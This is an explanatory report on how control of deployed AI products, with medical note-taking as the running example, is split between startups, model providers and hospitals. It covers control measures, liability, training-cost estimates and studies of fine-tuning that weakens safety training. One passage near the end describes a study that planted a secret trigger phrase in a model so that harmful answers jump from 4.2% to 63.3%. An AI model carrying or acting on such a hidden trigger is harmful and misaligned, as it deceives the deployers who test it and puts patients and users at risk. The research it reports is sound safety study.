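# How responsibility for controlling deployed AI is divided between small startups and large model providers

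## Who is in the chain and what controlling an AI product means

Most companies that sell AI products use AI that another company built. A few large companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train general-purpose models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and can then summarise, translate, write code or answer questions on almost any subject. Thousands of other companies, many of them small, build products on these models and sell them to hospitals, law firms, banks and the public. If one of those products writes a false diagnosis into a patient's record, at least two companies had some chance to prevent it. A founder, a regulator or eventually a court has to decide which company is responsible for controlling the product and which pays when control fails.

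The model provider is the company that trains and maintains the general-purpose model. The startup is the small company that sells the product, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it, such as a hospital.

Many people would say that whoever sells the product should control it. The customer has a contract with the seller and may never learn whose model is inside. Companies close to the customer also know best how people use the product. Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* grants this last point but argues against rules that bind those companies alone. NTIA's *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), part of a report by the US government's telecommunications agency, cites a comment from the Center for Data Innovation that goes further down the chain, urging regulators to watch the operators who deploy algorithms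 rather than the developers, because operators make the decisions that matter most for society.

The case for holding whoever trained the model responsible rests on efficiency and knowledge. A provider can stop its model from reproducing private training data once, for everybody. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that otherwise every downstream company would have to build its own overlapping safeguard, with less reliable results. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) observes that providers also tend to have the money and staff for the work.

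Each argument is sound, but for different risks. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) explain in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that developers know how their models tend to fail but not how customers will use them, while the firms that adapt and use the models know the setting but may never hear of the failures. A rule that puts all responsibility on one company therefore makes it answer for problems it can neither see nor change. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, was particularly concerned with small suppliers, which may lack the power, access or capability to deal with every risk in what they sell. NTIA concluded that both sides should be accountable according to their roles, which is hard to dispute but leaves open what each role includes.

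### The companies in the chain

Abridge, an American company whose software listens to medical consultations and drafts the doctor's note, works with companies and people in nearly every role in the chain. The chain begins with computing suppliers such as Nvidia, which designs the chips that train and run models, and the cloud companies that rent out machines containing those chips. OpenAI is the model provider, and its models power part of Abridge's product (OpenAI, 2026). Abridge is in the startup's position, although it is no longer small and reports having more than 300 health systems as customers (Abridge, 2026). One of them, the Chicago hospital group Northwestern Medicine, is the deployer, and its clinicians are the users, who review and sign each note. The patient is what Reed and colleagues call the recipient, someone who experiences what the AI does without having had any part in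 producing it.

The word "deployer" means different things in different documents. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, distinguishes providers of general-purpose models, providers of AI systems and deployers. Under the Act, Abridge is a system provider and Northwestern is a deployer. Reed and colleagues use "deployer" for the firm in the middle, which adapts the model, and call the hospital the "user". A clause that binds "the deployer" can therefore apply to either Abridge or Northwestern, depending on who drafted it.

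Companies also hold several roles at once. Nvidia sells chips, publishes its own models and, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Abridge Seeks to Connect Care Delivery, Payment, Research*, invests in Abridge. OpenAI rents its models to companies that serve hospitals and also sells hospitals its own product, ChatGPT for Healthcare. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) extracted the relationships between about 9,700 organisations from more than 13,000 public documents and concluded that they look more like a network than a line. Their search began from 36 model providers and could not cover private deals, so the map is densest around the large companies and probably sparse around the smallest startups. When dividing responsibility, it is useful to ask which role a company played in a particular product.

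### Three kinds of startup

How much a startup can do about its product depends on how it came by the model.

The simplest arrangement is for a startup to rent a model through an API (application programming interface). The startup sends requests over the internet to a model on the provider's computers and receives answers. It writes the instructions that go with each request and the software around the model, but it never has a copy of the model. The provider controls the model's underlying behavior and decides when to replace it with a new version and whether to continue the service. In June 2026, according to Fast Company Middle East, the US government required Anthropic to restrict foreign nationals' access to its two newest models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it temporarily withdrew the models from everyone, including paying businesses.

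Other startups take an open-weight model and fine-tune it. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine a model's answers. Once a developer publishes them, anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and alter it, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the full weights of its Kimi K3 model within weeks of the Anthropic episode. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes how a European university hospital ran the open-weight model Qwen3-235B inside its own network, where 1,028 staff used it over five months for tasks such as summarising records and drafting notes.

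Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data, often for one trade. It typically costs less than 1% of the original training, according to research that Williams and colleagues cite. They also cite an experiment in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakened a model's safety training, so a startup can undo some of the developer's safety work without noticing. Some providers let customers fine-tune closed models too. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes two sellers of legal software that did this with OpenAI's models. OpenAI supplied the model and the computing infrastructure, and the sellers supplied legal data and expertise. This shared work makes it harder to say who is at fault for a bad answer.

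Finally, a startup can train its own model from scratch. It then has no provider above it to rely on or share the blame with. Most companies can't afford to train a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, but cost is less of a barrier for a small model with a narrow task. The 36 providers on Cen and colleagues' starting list include Google and Microsoft, but also far smaller companies such as Reka and Cartesia.

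One company can be all three kinds in different parts of its product. *Early Access Impact Results from OpenAI's GPT-5.5* (Asawa, Sanders and Gupta, 2026) explains that Abridge trains some models on its own data and rents OpenAI's for other features. Abridge is also building a model for clinical conversations on Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron family. It is therefore best to apply the three kinds feature by feature.

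"Small" needs similar care, because a company can have few staff and a lot of money. Fierce Healthcare's *Abridge launches generative AI tool for emergency medicine* reported that Abridge had raised $212.5 million by the time it launched the tool, including $150 million in a single round. A firm of a dozen people with similar funding could buy computing power, hire outside testers and pay a large claim for damages, but it would still have only a dozen people to read error reports, including on nights and weekends. A rule that exempts firms by headcount will treat such a company differently from one that exempts them by revenue or funding, and neither rule accounts for how many patients the company's product affects.

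### A twelve-person company

As an example, an invented company with twelve employees, none of whom works on safety full time, sells hospitals and general practices software that summarises doctors' notes. When a doctor opens a patient's file, the software collects the notes, adds written instructions and sends both through an API to a large provider's model. The model returns a summary, which the doctor is supposed to read, correct and approve before it enters the record. The company has not trained or fine-tuned a model and holds no weights.

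Fast Company Middle East uses a similar product to show how the safety work is divided. The provider decides on training, general evaluation, safeguards and documentation, while the software company decides on clinical validation, human review and error monitoring. The provider cannot foresee every clinical use, and the software company cannot easily find weaknesses that came with the model.

It is arguable whether the notes company counts as a developer. Williams and colleagues define a downstream developer as anyone who modifies another company's model, including from the outside, such as with detailed prompts or programs that structure the model's work. They exclude firms that use a model as it comes. The notes company is close to that line, and a few weeks of engineering could make it a downstream developer.

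### What control consists of

A control measure is any step that keeps a deployed AI product within its intended limits. Eight kinds matter for a product like this one:

- Training for safe behaviour: the developer shapes the model's habits during training, for instance by rewarding it for refusing dangerous requests or for admitting that a record is unclear.
- Testing before release: people or programs try the model, and then the whole product, on realistic and on hostile cases before customers get it.
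- Input and output filters: separate programs check what goes into the model and what comes out. One might hold back any summary that names a drug missing from the original notes.
- Limits on tools and permissions: the software can reach only what its task requires. The summariser can read one patient's file but cannot issue a prescription.
- Human approval: a person must accept the output before it has any effect.
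- Monitoring: someone samples and measures what the product does in daily use.
- Incident response: after a failure, the companies stop the harm, tell the people affected, find the cause and pass the news to whoever can fix it.
- Updating or withdrawing the model: a company replaces a faulty version or switches it off.

Both a model's provider and the companies that build products on it can test it. OpenAI reports that more than 260 physicians have reviewed over 600,000 of its models' outputs. Abridge still ran its own tests before adopting GPT-5.5, grading the model on criteria including clinical accuracy, completeness and faithfulness to the conversation. Its policy is to reject a model that improves on one criterion but gets materially worse on others. Abridge published its favourable results as a launch partner on the day OpenAI announced the model, so they are weak evidence about GPT-5.5's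 quality. They do suggest that a company that rents a model can test it seriously if it has clinicians to write the tests.

Medical software relies on human approval more than on any other measure, and a case similar to that of the invented company shows how it can fail. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) reports that a healthy London man in his twenties was invited to a diabetic eye screening. A summary in his record, generated by Anima Health's tool Annie, wrongly listed Type 2 diabetes and probable angina, and gave the hospital's address as "456 Care Road" in "Health City". He had been to hospital with tonsillitis around that time. According to a National Health Service (NHS) representative, a member of staff noticed the mistake and began to correct it, but was distracted and saved the original version. The representative called this a one-off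 human error. Another NHS employee told Nolan that such errors are fairly inevitable when a system produces completely inaccurate summaries. Both can be right, because the staff member made a mistake but too much depended on that final check. Even a crude output filter would probably have stopped an address in "Health City".

Subtler mistakes get past both filters and readers. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes an AI note-taker that dropped the word "null" from the test result "null demyelination", so the patient heard about nerve damage that the test had not found. The note read fluently, and a busy clinician had no obvious reason to question it. *One note in three* (2026), a census of errors in notes from three products already in use, recorded 618 findings.

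Monitoring should catch problems that approval misses, but it cannot rely on complaints. In Yuksel's hospital, users sent less feedback once the assistant became routine, and Yuksel concluded that automated monitoring was also necessary. Pieces Technologies, a Texas company that sells clinical summaries, told Healthcare Dive that its system picks summaries at random for review and that a second AI checks them against the medical record for severe hallucinations (statements the model made up).

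### Duty and liability

Legal responsibility for controlling an AI product takes two forms: duties, which are what a firm must do in advance to keep its AI under control, and liability, which is its obligation to pay for harm afterwards. If the law requires the notes company to test every new version on real clinical notes, the company breaches its duty by skipping a test, even if no patient is harmed. If a patient is harmed, a court may order the company to pay even if it ran every test.

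The EU has separate laws for duty and liability. The AI Act assigns obligations to companies along the chain, while the revised Product Liability Directive, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) summarises it, extends strict liability (an obligation to pay without proof of fault) to the makers of defective software and components. In England, the NHS's registry of AI note-taking tools requires suppliers to meet standards on clinical safety, technology and data protection, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NHS urges sector to take advantage of AI scribes* (2026). Suppliers certify their own compliance, so the effect of this duty depends on how carefully they check.

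Authorities can also act before anyone proves an injury. In 2024 the Texas attorney general reached a settlement with Pieces over its advertising, which promised a severe hallucination rate below 1 in 100,000. The attorney general's office alleged that the company's figures were probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals. Pieces denied any wrongdoing, and the settlement was not financial, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. Pieces also objected that the industry has no common standard for classifying hallucination risk in clinical summaries. That complaint is fair, but it affects duty more than liability, because a rule about acceptable error rates needs an agreed way to count errors, while a court can examine a single wrong summary and the patient it injured.

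Duty and liability need not fall on the same company. A contract might make the notes company pay for every claim even though only the provider can retrain the model. An insurer could cover those claims, but it would not do the testing.

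## What it costs to train a frontier model and who can afford it

The twelve-person notes company rents its model because it could not pay to train a comparable one. Most startups are in the same position, which is one reason to rely on the provider for safety. If only a few rich companies can build the most capable models, a regulator could make them do most of the safety work and largely leave their customers alone. That plan works only if training is expensive now and stays expensive. Anyone can check whether it is expensive now with public figures and some arithmetic.

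### Estimating the cost of a training run

Training a model means adjusting its parameters (another word for its weights) until it predicts text well. This takes an enormous number of additions and multiplications. Developers call each one a FLOP, short for floating-point operation, and the total for a whole run is the model's training compute. A common rule of thumb estimates it from the size of the model and the amount of text:

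training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. For each token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more operations, for a total of about six per parameter per token. Some models use only part of their parameters for any one token, and for those the rule counts only the active part. The rule covers pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text, but not the reinforcement learning that follows, in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards for good answers.

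A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs 6 × 10^11 × 1.5×10^13 operations, or 9×10^24 FLOP. To convert operations into dollars, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, use this formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

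Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that goes into useful training. It is below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. The 3,600 converts seconds into hours. If each chip performs 4×10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, the run takes 6.25 million chip-hours and costs $12.5 million. A run of 10^26 FLOP, about eleven times larger, would cost about $140 million.

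Those inputs are a little optimistic. Denain and Wu used the peak speed of Nvidia's H800 chip, 9.89×10^14 operations a second, so 4×10^14 would mean a utilisation of 40%. They assumed 15% to 35% for pretraining, and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. The H800 has the same peak speed as Nvidia's H100 but slower memory and connections, so companies with better chips may achieve higher utilisation. The table applies both sets of assumptions to three sizes of run.

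| Training compute | 40% utilisation, $2 an hour | Denain and Wu's cheapest case | Midpoint (25%, $2.25) | Dearest case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9×10^24 FLOP | $12.5 million | $11 million | $23 million | $51 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | $140 million | $120 million | $250 million | $560 million |
| 10^27 FLOP | $1.4 billion | $1.2 billion | $2.5 billion | $5.6 billion |

The last row matches an outside guess about one of Anthropic's largest models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, from Forecasting AI Futures, quotes the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who speculated from Anthropic's total chip supply that Claude Mythos took around 10^27 FLOP to train.

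Chip prices and speeds keep changing, so the table is reliable only to an order of magnitude. Todd suggests in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that computing prices may have been rising in 2026. But training could cost less if chips stored numbers less precisely, because they would work faster. The H800 reaches about 1.5×10^15 operations a second in an 8-bit format, which would cut the chip-hours by about a third at the same utilisation.

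Willison (2025) reproduced a note in which Anthropic said Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train and was not a 10^26 FLOP model. This reported cost fits the estimates reasonably well, since $30 million buys about 1.2×10^25 FLOP at the midpoint prices.

To finish a 10^26 FLOP run in 90 days, a company would also need to keep about 52,000 chips busy at once, under the midpoint assumptions. A small model with 8 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens needs only about 5×10^22 FLOP, which costs roughly $70,000 to $120,000. The notes company could perhaps afford that, but the result would be far weaker than the model it rents.

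### What the price of a run leaves out

Before the final run, a company carries out smaller experiments, generates training data, and trains some models that it never releases. Denain and Wu compared the cost of final runs with total spending on research computing at three companies. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, 9.6% of it on final runs for the models it released. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers that published their accounts when they joined the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. At those ratios, a company that spends $250 million on final runs would spend between $1.1 billion and $2.6 billion on total research computing.

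The ratios are rough. MiniMax's depends heavily on one model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, close to the others.

Developers also pay for staff and for answering users' requests. In a breakdown of AI companies' spending, Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025 against revenue of $4.5 billion. Of that spending, $4.1 billion went on research computing, $2.7 billion on serving users, and $2.9 billion on staff and everything else. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, spent $314 million in the first nine months of 2025, including $142 million on research computing and $48 million on staff, and earned $53 million. The Anthropic figures are less certain than MiniMax's because they come from press reports of the company's projections rather than from company accounts. Neither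 breakdown separates out the cost of data, such as licences for text or fees for the experts who write examples.

Spending has since grown very quickly. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Only part of the 2026 spending went on training, and the final run is now one of a frontier company's smaller expenses. Even at the highest price in the table, a 10^26 run would have cost only about 6% of that quarter's total.

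Anthropic's third-quarter costs included $5.0 billion for computing under short-term commitments, according to its stock market filing (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The company described this computing as significantly more expensive than comparable capacity under multi-year deals. It has also signed about $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI.

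### How many companies can pay

*What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, May 2026) lists seven frontier models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek. Epoch AI counted five companies at the frontier in late 2025, based on computing power rather than the models themselves.

High training costs help to limit the number of companies that train frontier models. A training run costs the same whether ten customers use the model or ten million, so the company with the most customers can recover the cost by charging each one the least. A newcomer has to raise the whole sum before it has any customers. It also needs somewhere to run the model, and Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion. Large providers can rent or build on that scale because of their sales. *An update on AI's most important number*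 (You and Bye, 2026) extrapolates from recent sales to put the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion a year. China's six leading AI companies together have about a tenth of that revenue.

Despite this concentration, a company can still overtake the market leader. You and Bye describe how Anthropic, which started 2025 with about $1 billion in annual revenue, overtook OpenAI. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational computing power at the end of 2025, and that most of the total lay outside the frontier companies. A new developer with enough money could in principle rent some of that.

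Forecasts suggest that many more models will be this large. At least 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP by June 2025, but only a handful had passed 10^26. Lawmakers use both compute levels as thresholds. Sexton cites an Epoch AI projection of 357 models above 10^25 and 239 above 10^26 by 2030. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, cites a nearer-term Epoch AI projection of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027.

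These are counts of models, and one company can release many. Seven companies with 34 large models each would account for the whole 2030 projection of models above 10^26. The projection Sexton cites also dates from May 2025, before Anthropic disclosed how little compute some of its best models had used.

### Why the same ability keeps getting cheaper

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so a developer needs about a sixth as much compute to reach the same performance a year later. To compare models from different years that had never taken the same test, the paper puts the results of many tests on one scale.

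If that rate continued and chip prices did not change, a model that costs $250 million to train today would cost about $42 million to match in a year and $7 million in two. The rate for useful work may be lower, because developers tune newer models to do well on popular tests and test questions leak into training data. A newer model can therefore equal an older one's score without being as capable.

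The cost of using models has fallen even faster. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) found that the cost of a given level of performance has dropped about thirteenfold a year since 2023, across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. This helps startups that rent models, but the figure does not measure the cost of training one.

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). According to that article, as reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, most Claude models released in 2026, including some that had advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP in training. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion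 on the forum LessWrong, adds that Anthropic staff confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

The word "most" leaves room for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply to backslashN that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26. Still, at the prices in the table, the final runs of several of the year's best models probably cost a few hundred million dollars at most. A well-funded newcomer could raise that much, but it could not easily buy the years of experiments through which Anthropic learned to use computing power so well.

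Followers can avoid some of those experiments. Companies publish some of their methods, others spread through rumours, and knowing that something is possible saves a follower from testing dead ends. A developer can also use distillation, which means training its model on the answers of a stronger one. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's allegation that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. They reasoned that companies that copy should spend less on experiments, leaving a larger share for final runs. MiniMax's accounts fit that pattern but Z.ai's do not, and with only three companies to compare, Denain and Wu drew no firm conclusion about how much followers save.

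Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at cybersecurity tasks in October 2026, performed as well on them as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Anyone who downloads such a model gets those abilities without paying for the training.

Training a frontier model is getting more expensive, even as it gets cheaper to match the abilities of earlier models. Leading companies use efficiency gains to build better models rather than to cut spending, which is how Anthropic's computing bill can grow fourfold a year while its individual models use modest amounts of compute. A rule based on training cost has to specify whether it is aimed at the newest abilities or at any model above a fixed level of ability, because the two versions would cover very different numbers of companies.

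### What cost has to do with responsibility

The cost of training could matter because it limits the number of companies to supervise, favours sellers that can spread the cost of safety work over many customers, selects for companies that can pay, and gives those companies power over their customers. Cheap training would change each of these effects differently.

A regulator can get to know each of seven companies and read all their test results, which would be much harder with two hundred. This argument depends most directly on high training costs. backslashN worried that Anthropic's disclosure undermines plans for international agreements that track large computing clusters, because a smaller, unmonitored cluster might now be enough to train a dangerous model. Another commenter concluded that secret projects would also be easier to run, so a negotiated pause in AI development could not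 last as long.

Nesov answered that it depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. He supposed that Claude Fable 5 took 3×10^26 FLOP to train and that newer methods are about three times as efficient. Matching it would then still take 10^26 FLOP, and matching its successor would take more. Both inputs are guesses, but the reasoning is sound for the newest abilities, which will keep appearing first at a few companies with a great deal of compute. This gives a regulator only a head start, which for cybersecurity lasts about half a year before anyone can download a model with similar abilities.

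A regulator could try to measure ability more directly. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, and that no developer cross a limit until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the exchange of data but saw drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model learns through reinforcement learning, which teaches it to write code and solve science problems. And since each company would adopt the limits voluntarily, the scheme would do little about a newcomer that chose not to join.

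**A large provider can spread safety costs across many customers.** Rijo reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in revenue over the previous twelve months. A hypothetical $12 million programme of safety tests would cost about $1,000 for each of them. The notes company could not afford the same tests alone.

This reason still holds when training is cheap, as long as startups keep renting models, because a provider can divide the cost of testing among thousands of customers. It doesn't hold for a startup that trains its own model, and cheaper training makes testing a larger share of that startup's costs. The $12 million testing programme would add about 5% to the cost of a $250 million training run. If the cost of training fell sixfold each year, the same run would cost about $7 million after two years, less than the tests unless testing became cheaper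 too. Companies under pressure to save money would then have a strong incentive to skip the tests.

A company that can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a single training run can usually afford a safety team too. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had $146.6 billion available, including a credit line, at the end of September 2026. It is much less clear that MiniMax could have afforded a large new safety expense in 2025, when it was spending about six times what it earned.

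How much a company spends on training is only a rough guide to its wealth and a poor measure of what it has left to spend. Anthropic, for example, made an operating loss in the same quarter and owes far more under its long-term computing commitments than it holds in cash and credit. If training becomes cheap, a company with few assets could own a very capable model, and training spending would no longer indicate wealth at all. A regulator who wants to know whether a company can afford a duty should look at its revenue and funding directly, as California's law already does in part. Providers with large sales could still afford duties that a twelve-person company could not, whatever either spent on training.

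When only a few companies sell the best models, a startup largely has to accept their terms. Cheap open-weight models give it an alternative and therefore some bargaining power. This kind of competition already seems to affect prices. Nolan reports that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026.

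A small startup should not expect too much from this. About 250 customers each pay Anthropic more than $10 million a year, and a provider has far more reason to negotiate with them than with the notes company. Customers also do not seem to be leaving in large numbers. Anthropic's net revenue retention, which compares existing customers' current spending with their spending a year earlier, was about 900%. A lower price is easier to get than a say in how the provider tests a model or when it replaces one, because a discount affects one customer's bill while a change to the model affects everyone who uses it.

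The notes company could end its dependence on the provider by switching to an open-weight model, but it would then have to repeat its tests on clinical notes and take over the safety work the provider had been doing, such as watching for misuse and correcting faults in the model. None of its twelve employees does that safety work full time.

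## Matching each control measure to the firm able to carry it out

The right firm for a control measure is usually the one that has access to the relevant part of the product, knows enough to change it well and can do so at the lowest cost. The notes company has no say in how its provider trains the model, and the provider has never seen the screen the company designed for doctors to approve summaries. Each firm can therefore carry out only some of the eight control measures.

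*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar rule for the whole industry. A firm should take on a safety task if it has enough information or capability to do something useful, if it could develop that capability, or if it is much better placed than others in the chain. Without the second condition, a firm could avoid a task by never learning how to do it.

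### The measures one by one

Only a firm that holds a model's weights can train it. A startup that rents access to a model can instruct it to flag unclear records, but cannot make it better at following instructions. A startup that downloads open weights can train its own copy, and one that builds a model can do all the training itself. The provider can usually do this training most cheaply.

Testing a model and testing the whole product require different knowledge. A tester may need direct access to the model or its training data to find the model's dangerous abilities or the limits of its knowledge, so Barrett and colleagues give this job to the developer. Testing the whole product requires realistic clinical notes and a clinician who can spot a missing allergy. The notes company can get both from its customers, while the provider would have to ask the notes company.

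Model providers and startups can both run filters. A provider's filters suit dangers that are the same everywhere, such as requests for help with a weapon, while a startup's suit mistakes that matter in its own field. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which came out of a 2024 workshop with the software platform GitHub, recommends filters at both levels.

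Whoever builds the product is responsible for permissions and human approval. *Responsibility follows control*, a 2026 essay by the founder of the website software Drupal, gives the example of an AI agent that proposes deleting an article. The website's software determines whether the agent has permission, whether anyone can undo the deletion and whether a record remains. A provider can train its model to be cautious, but it cannot take away access that a startup has granted. For human approval, the startup also depends on the hospital to give its doctors enough time to read what they are approving.

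Each firm monitors what it can observe. The provider handles requests from thousands of customers, so it can notice one form of misuse appearing in many places, which no single startup could. The startup can learn from doctors how often they correct a summary and which mistakes they find.

After an incident, the startup can stop its product and warn the hospitals within minutes, but it may need the provider to find out why the model failed. The provider may never hear about the failure unless the startup reports it. Barrett and colleagues ask downstream firms to report serious faults in a model, including near misses, because the same faults may affect other firms' products.

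Only the provider can repair or replace a rented model. The startup can stop using it, which protects its own customers but nobody else's.

The table summarizes these answers. "Alone" means the firm can carry out the measure without the other's cooperation, "with help" means it needs information or action from the other firm, and "cannot" means it has no way to do it. The last column describes a provider that offers its model through an API.

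| Control measure | Startup that rents | Startup that fine-tunes open weights | Startup that trains its own model | Model provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training for safe behaviour | Cannot | Alone | Alone | Alone |
| Testing the model | With help | With help | Alone | Alone |
| Testing the whole product | Alone | Alone | Alone | With help |
| Input and output filters | Alone | Alone | Alone | Alone, for general dangers |
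| Limits on tools and permissions | Alone | Alone | Alone | Cannot |
| Human approval | Alone | Alone | Alone | Cannot |
| Monitoring the product for errors | Alone | Alone | Alone | With help |
| Monitoring for misuse across the model's customers | Cannot | Cannot | Alone | Alone |
| Incident response | With help | With help | Alone | With help |
| Updating or withdrawing the model | Cannot | Alone, for its own copy | Alone | Alone |

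The entries describe access, and a firm with access may still lack money or staff. A startup that trains its own model has the access to carry out every measure alone, but a dozen people could not do all of them well. When a measure requires help from another firm, each firm may assume that the other is handling it. Partnership on AI warns that responsibilities can be missed in a complicated chain of firms, particularly when those at one end get poor documentation from those at the other.

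### What each firm cannot see

Each firm generally sees only the parts it manages, as Neumann and Singh point out in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026). The provider receives the clinical notes and returns the summary, but it doesn't know whether the reader is a surgeon about to operate or a clerk filing letters, and it doesn't see the doctor's corrections. It therefore has difficulty telling a serious omission, such as a missing allergy, from a minor one, such as a missing postcode.

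The startup can watch the model's answers but cannot examine the data and rewards that produced them, so it may inherit faults that it has no reason to look for. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) deliberately hid such a fault in a model. The model gave the most harmful type of answer to only 4.2% of ordinary test requests, but to 63.3% of the same requests when they included a secret phrase. A startup that ran only the ordinary test would have thought the model fairly safe. Accidental faults can also stay hidden until a customer enters something unusual.

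Open weights solve only part of this problem. A startup can inspect the parameters of a model it has downloaded, but the developer may not have published the training data. Another firm may also have fine-tuned the model before the startup downloaded it. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) describes how organisations take already fine-tuned models from public websites and reuse them without repeating the original safety training. A startup that does this relies on the work of two developers and may know little about either.

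### Whether ordinary fine-tuning weakens safeguards

A startup that fine-tunes a model might reasonably expect it to keep the developer's safety training, particularly if the startup's own data is harmless. Qi and colleagues tested that expectation in 2023 on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. They fine-tuned both models with one pass through Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of everyday instructions and answers. They gave each model 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 activities that the two companies' usage policies prohibited. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful, and the researchers calculated the share that received a 5.

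For GPT-3.5 Turbo, that share rose from 5.5% to 31.8% after fine-tuning on Alpaca and from 4.5% to 23.9% after Dolly. For Llama-2, it rose from 0.3% to 16.1% after Alpaca and from 0.6% to 12.1% after Dolly. The researchers suggested that the models might be forgetting their safety training, or that training a model to be more helpful might conflict with training it to refuse.

They also tried adding examples of safe refusals to the Alpaca data. GPT-3.5 Turbo's share fell from 31.8% to 19.7% with 500 examples and to 22.1% with 1,000, but the model remained far less safe than before fine-tuning.

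These models are now old, but newer ones show the same weakness. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on harmless data about mathematics, code, medicine, law or general instructions. The rate at which the models refused harmful requests, averaged over seven tests, fell in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and subject.

The fall in refusal rates varied widely with the training data and the model. Fine-tuning on mathematics lowered them by at most 5.6 percentage points, while fine-tuning on general instructions lowered them by 26 to 44. Fine-tuning on code barely changed Qwen3-4B's refusal rate but reduced Llama-3.2-3B's from 78.1% to 13.6%. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences mean little, but a drop of 64.5 points is too large to dismiss as chance. The company behind the study licenses the software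 it used to measure and repair the damage.

Seth and colleagues also built a medical assistant by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors. Fine-tuning lowered the model's refusal rate on one standard test from 87.0% to 57.5%, but its score on medical exam questions only fell from 52.5% to 50.6%. A startup that tested only medical knowledge would have seen little sign of the drop in refusals.

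The data that a startup uses can make the problem worse. *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* reports an experiment that fine-tuned models on 5,000 pairs of real customer-service messages about bookings. The models strongly refused 42.6% of harmful test requests on average before fine-tuning, and a single-digit percentage afterwards. The decline was worst when the messages still contained personal data, which clinical notes are full of. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* found that compliance with unsafe requests rose fourfold in some settings, depending on the language of the training data and of the test.

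Studies of medical models already available have less consistent results. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models with 1,100 risky medical questions on subjects such as poisoning and overdoses. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of them, compared with 61.2% for a medical version called UltraMedical and 4.8% for another medical version of the same model. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), however, found that the UltraMedical models it tested were consistently safer than the originals, while three other families of medical models were less safe than theirs.

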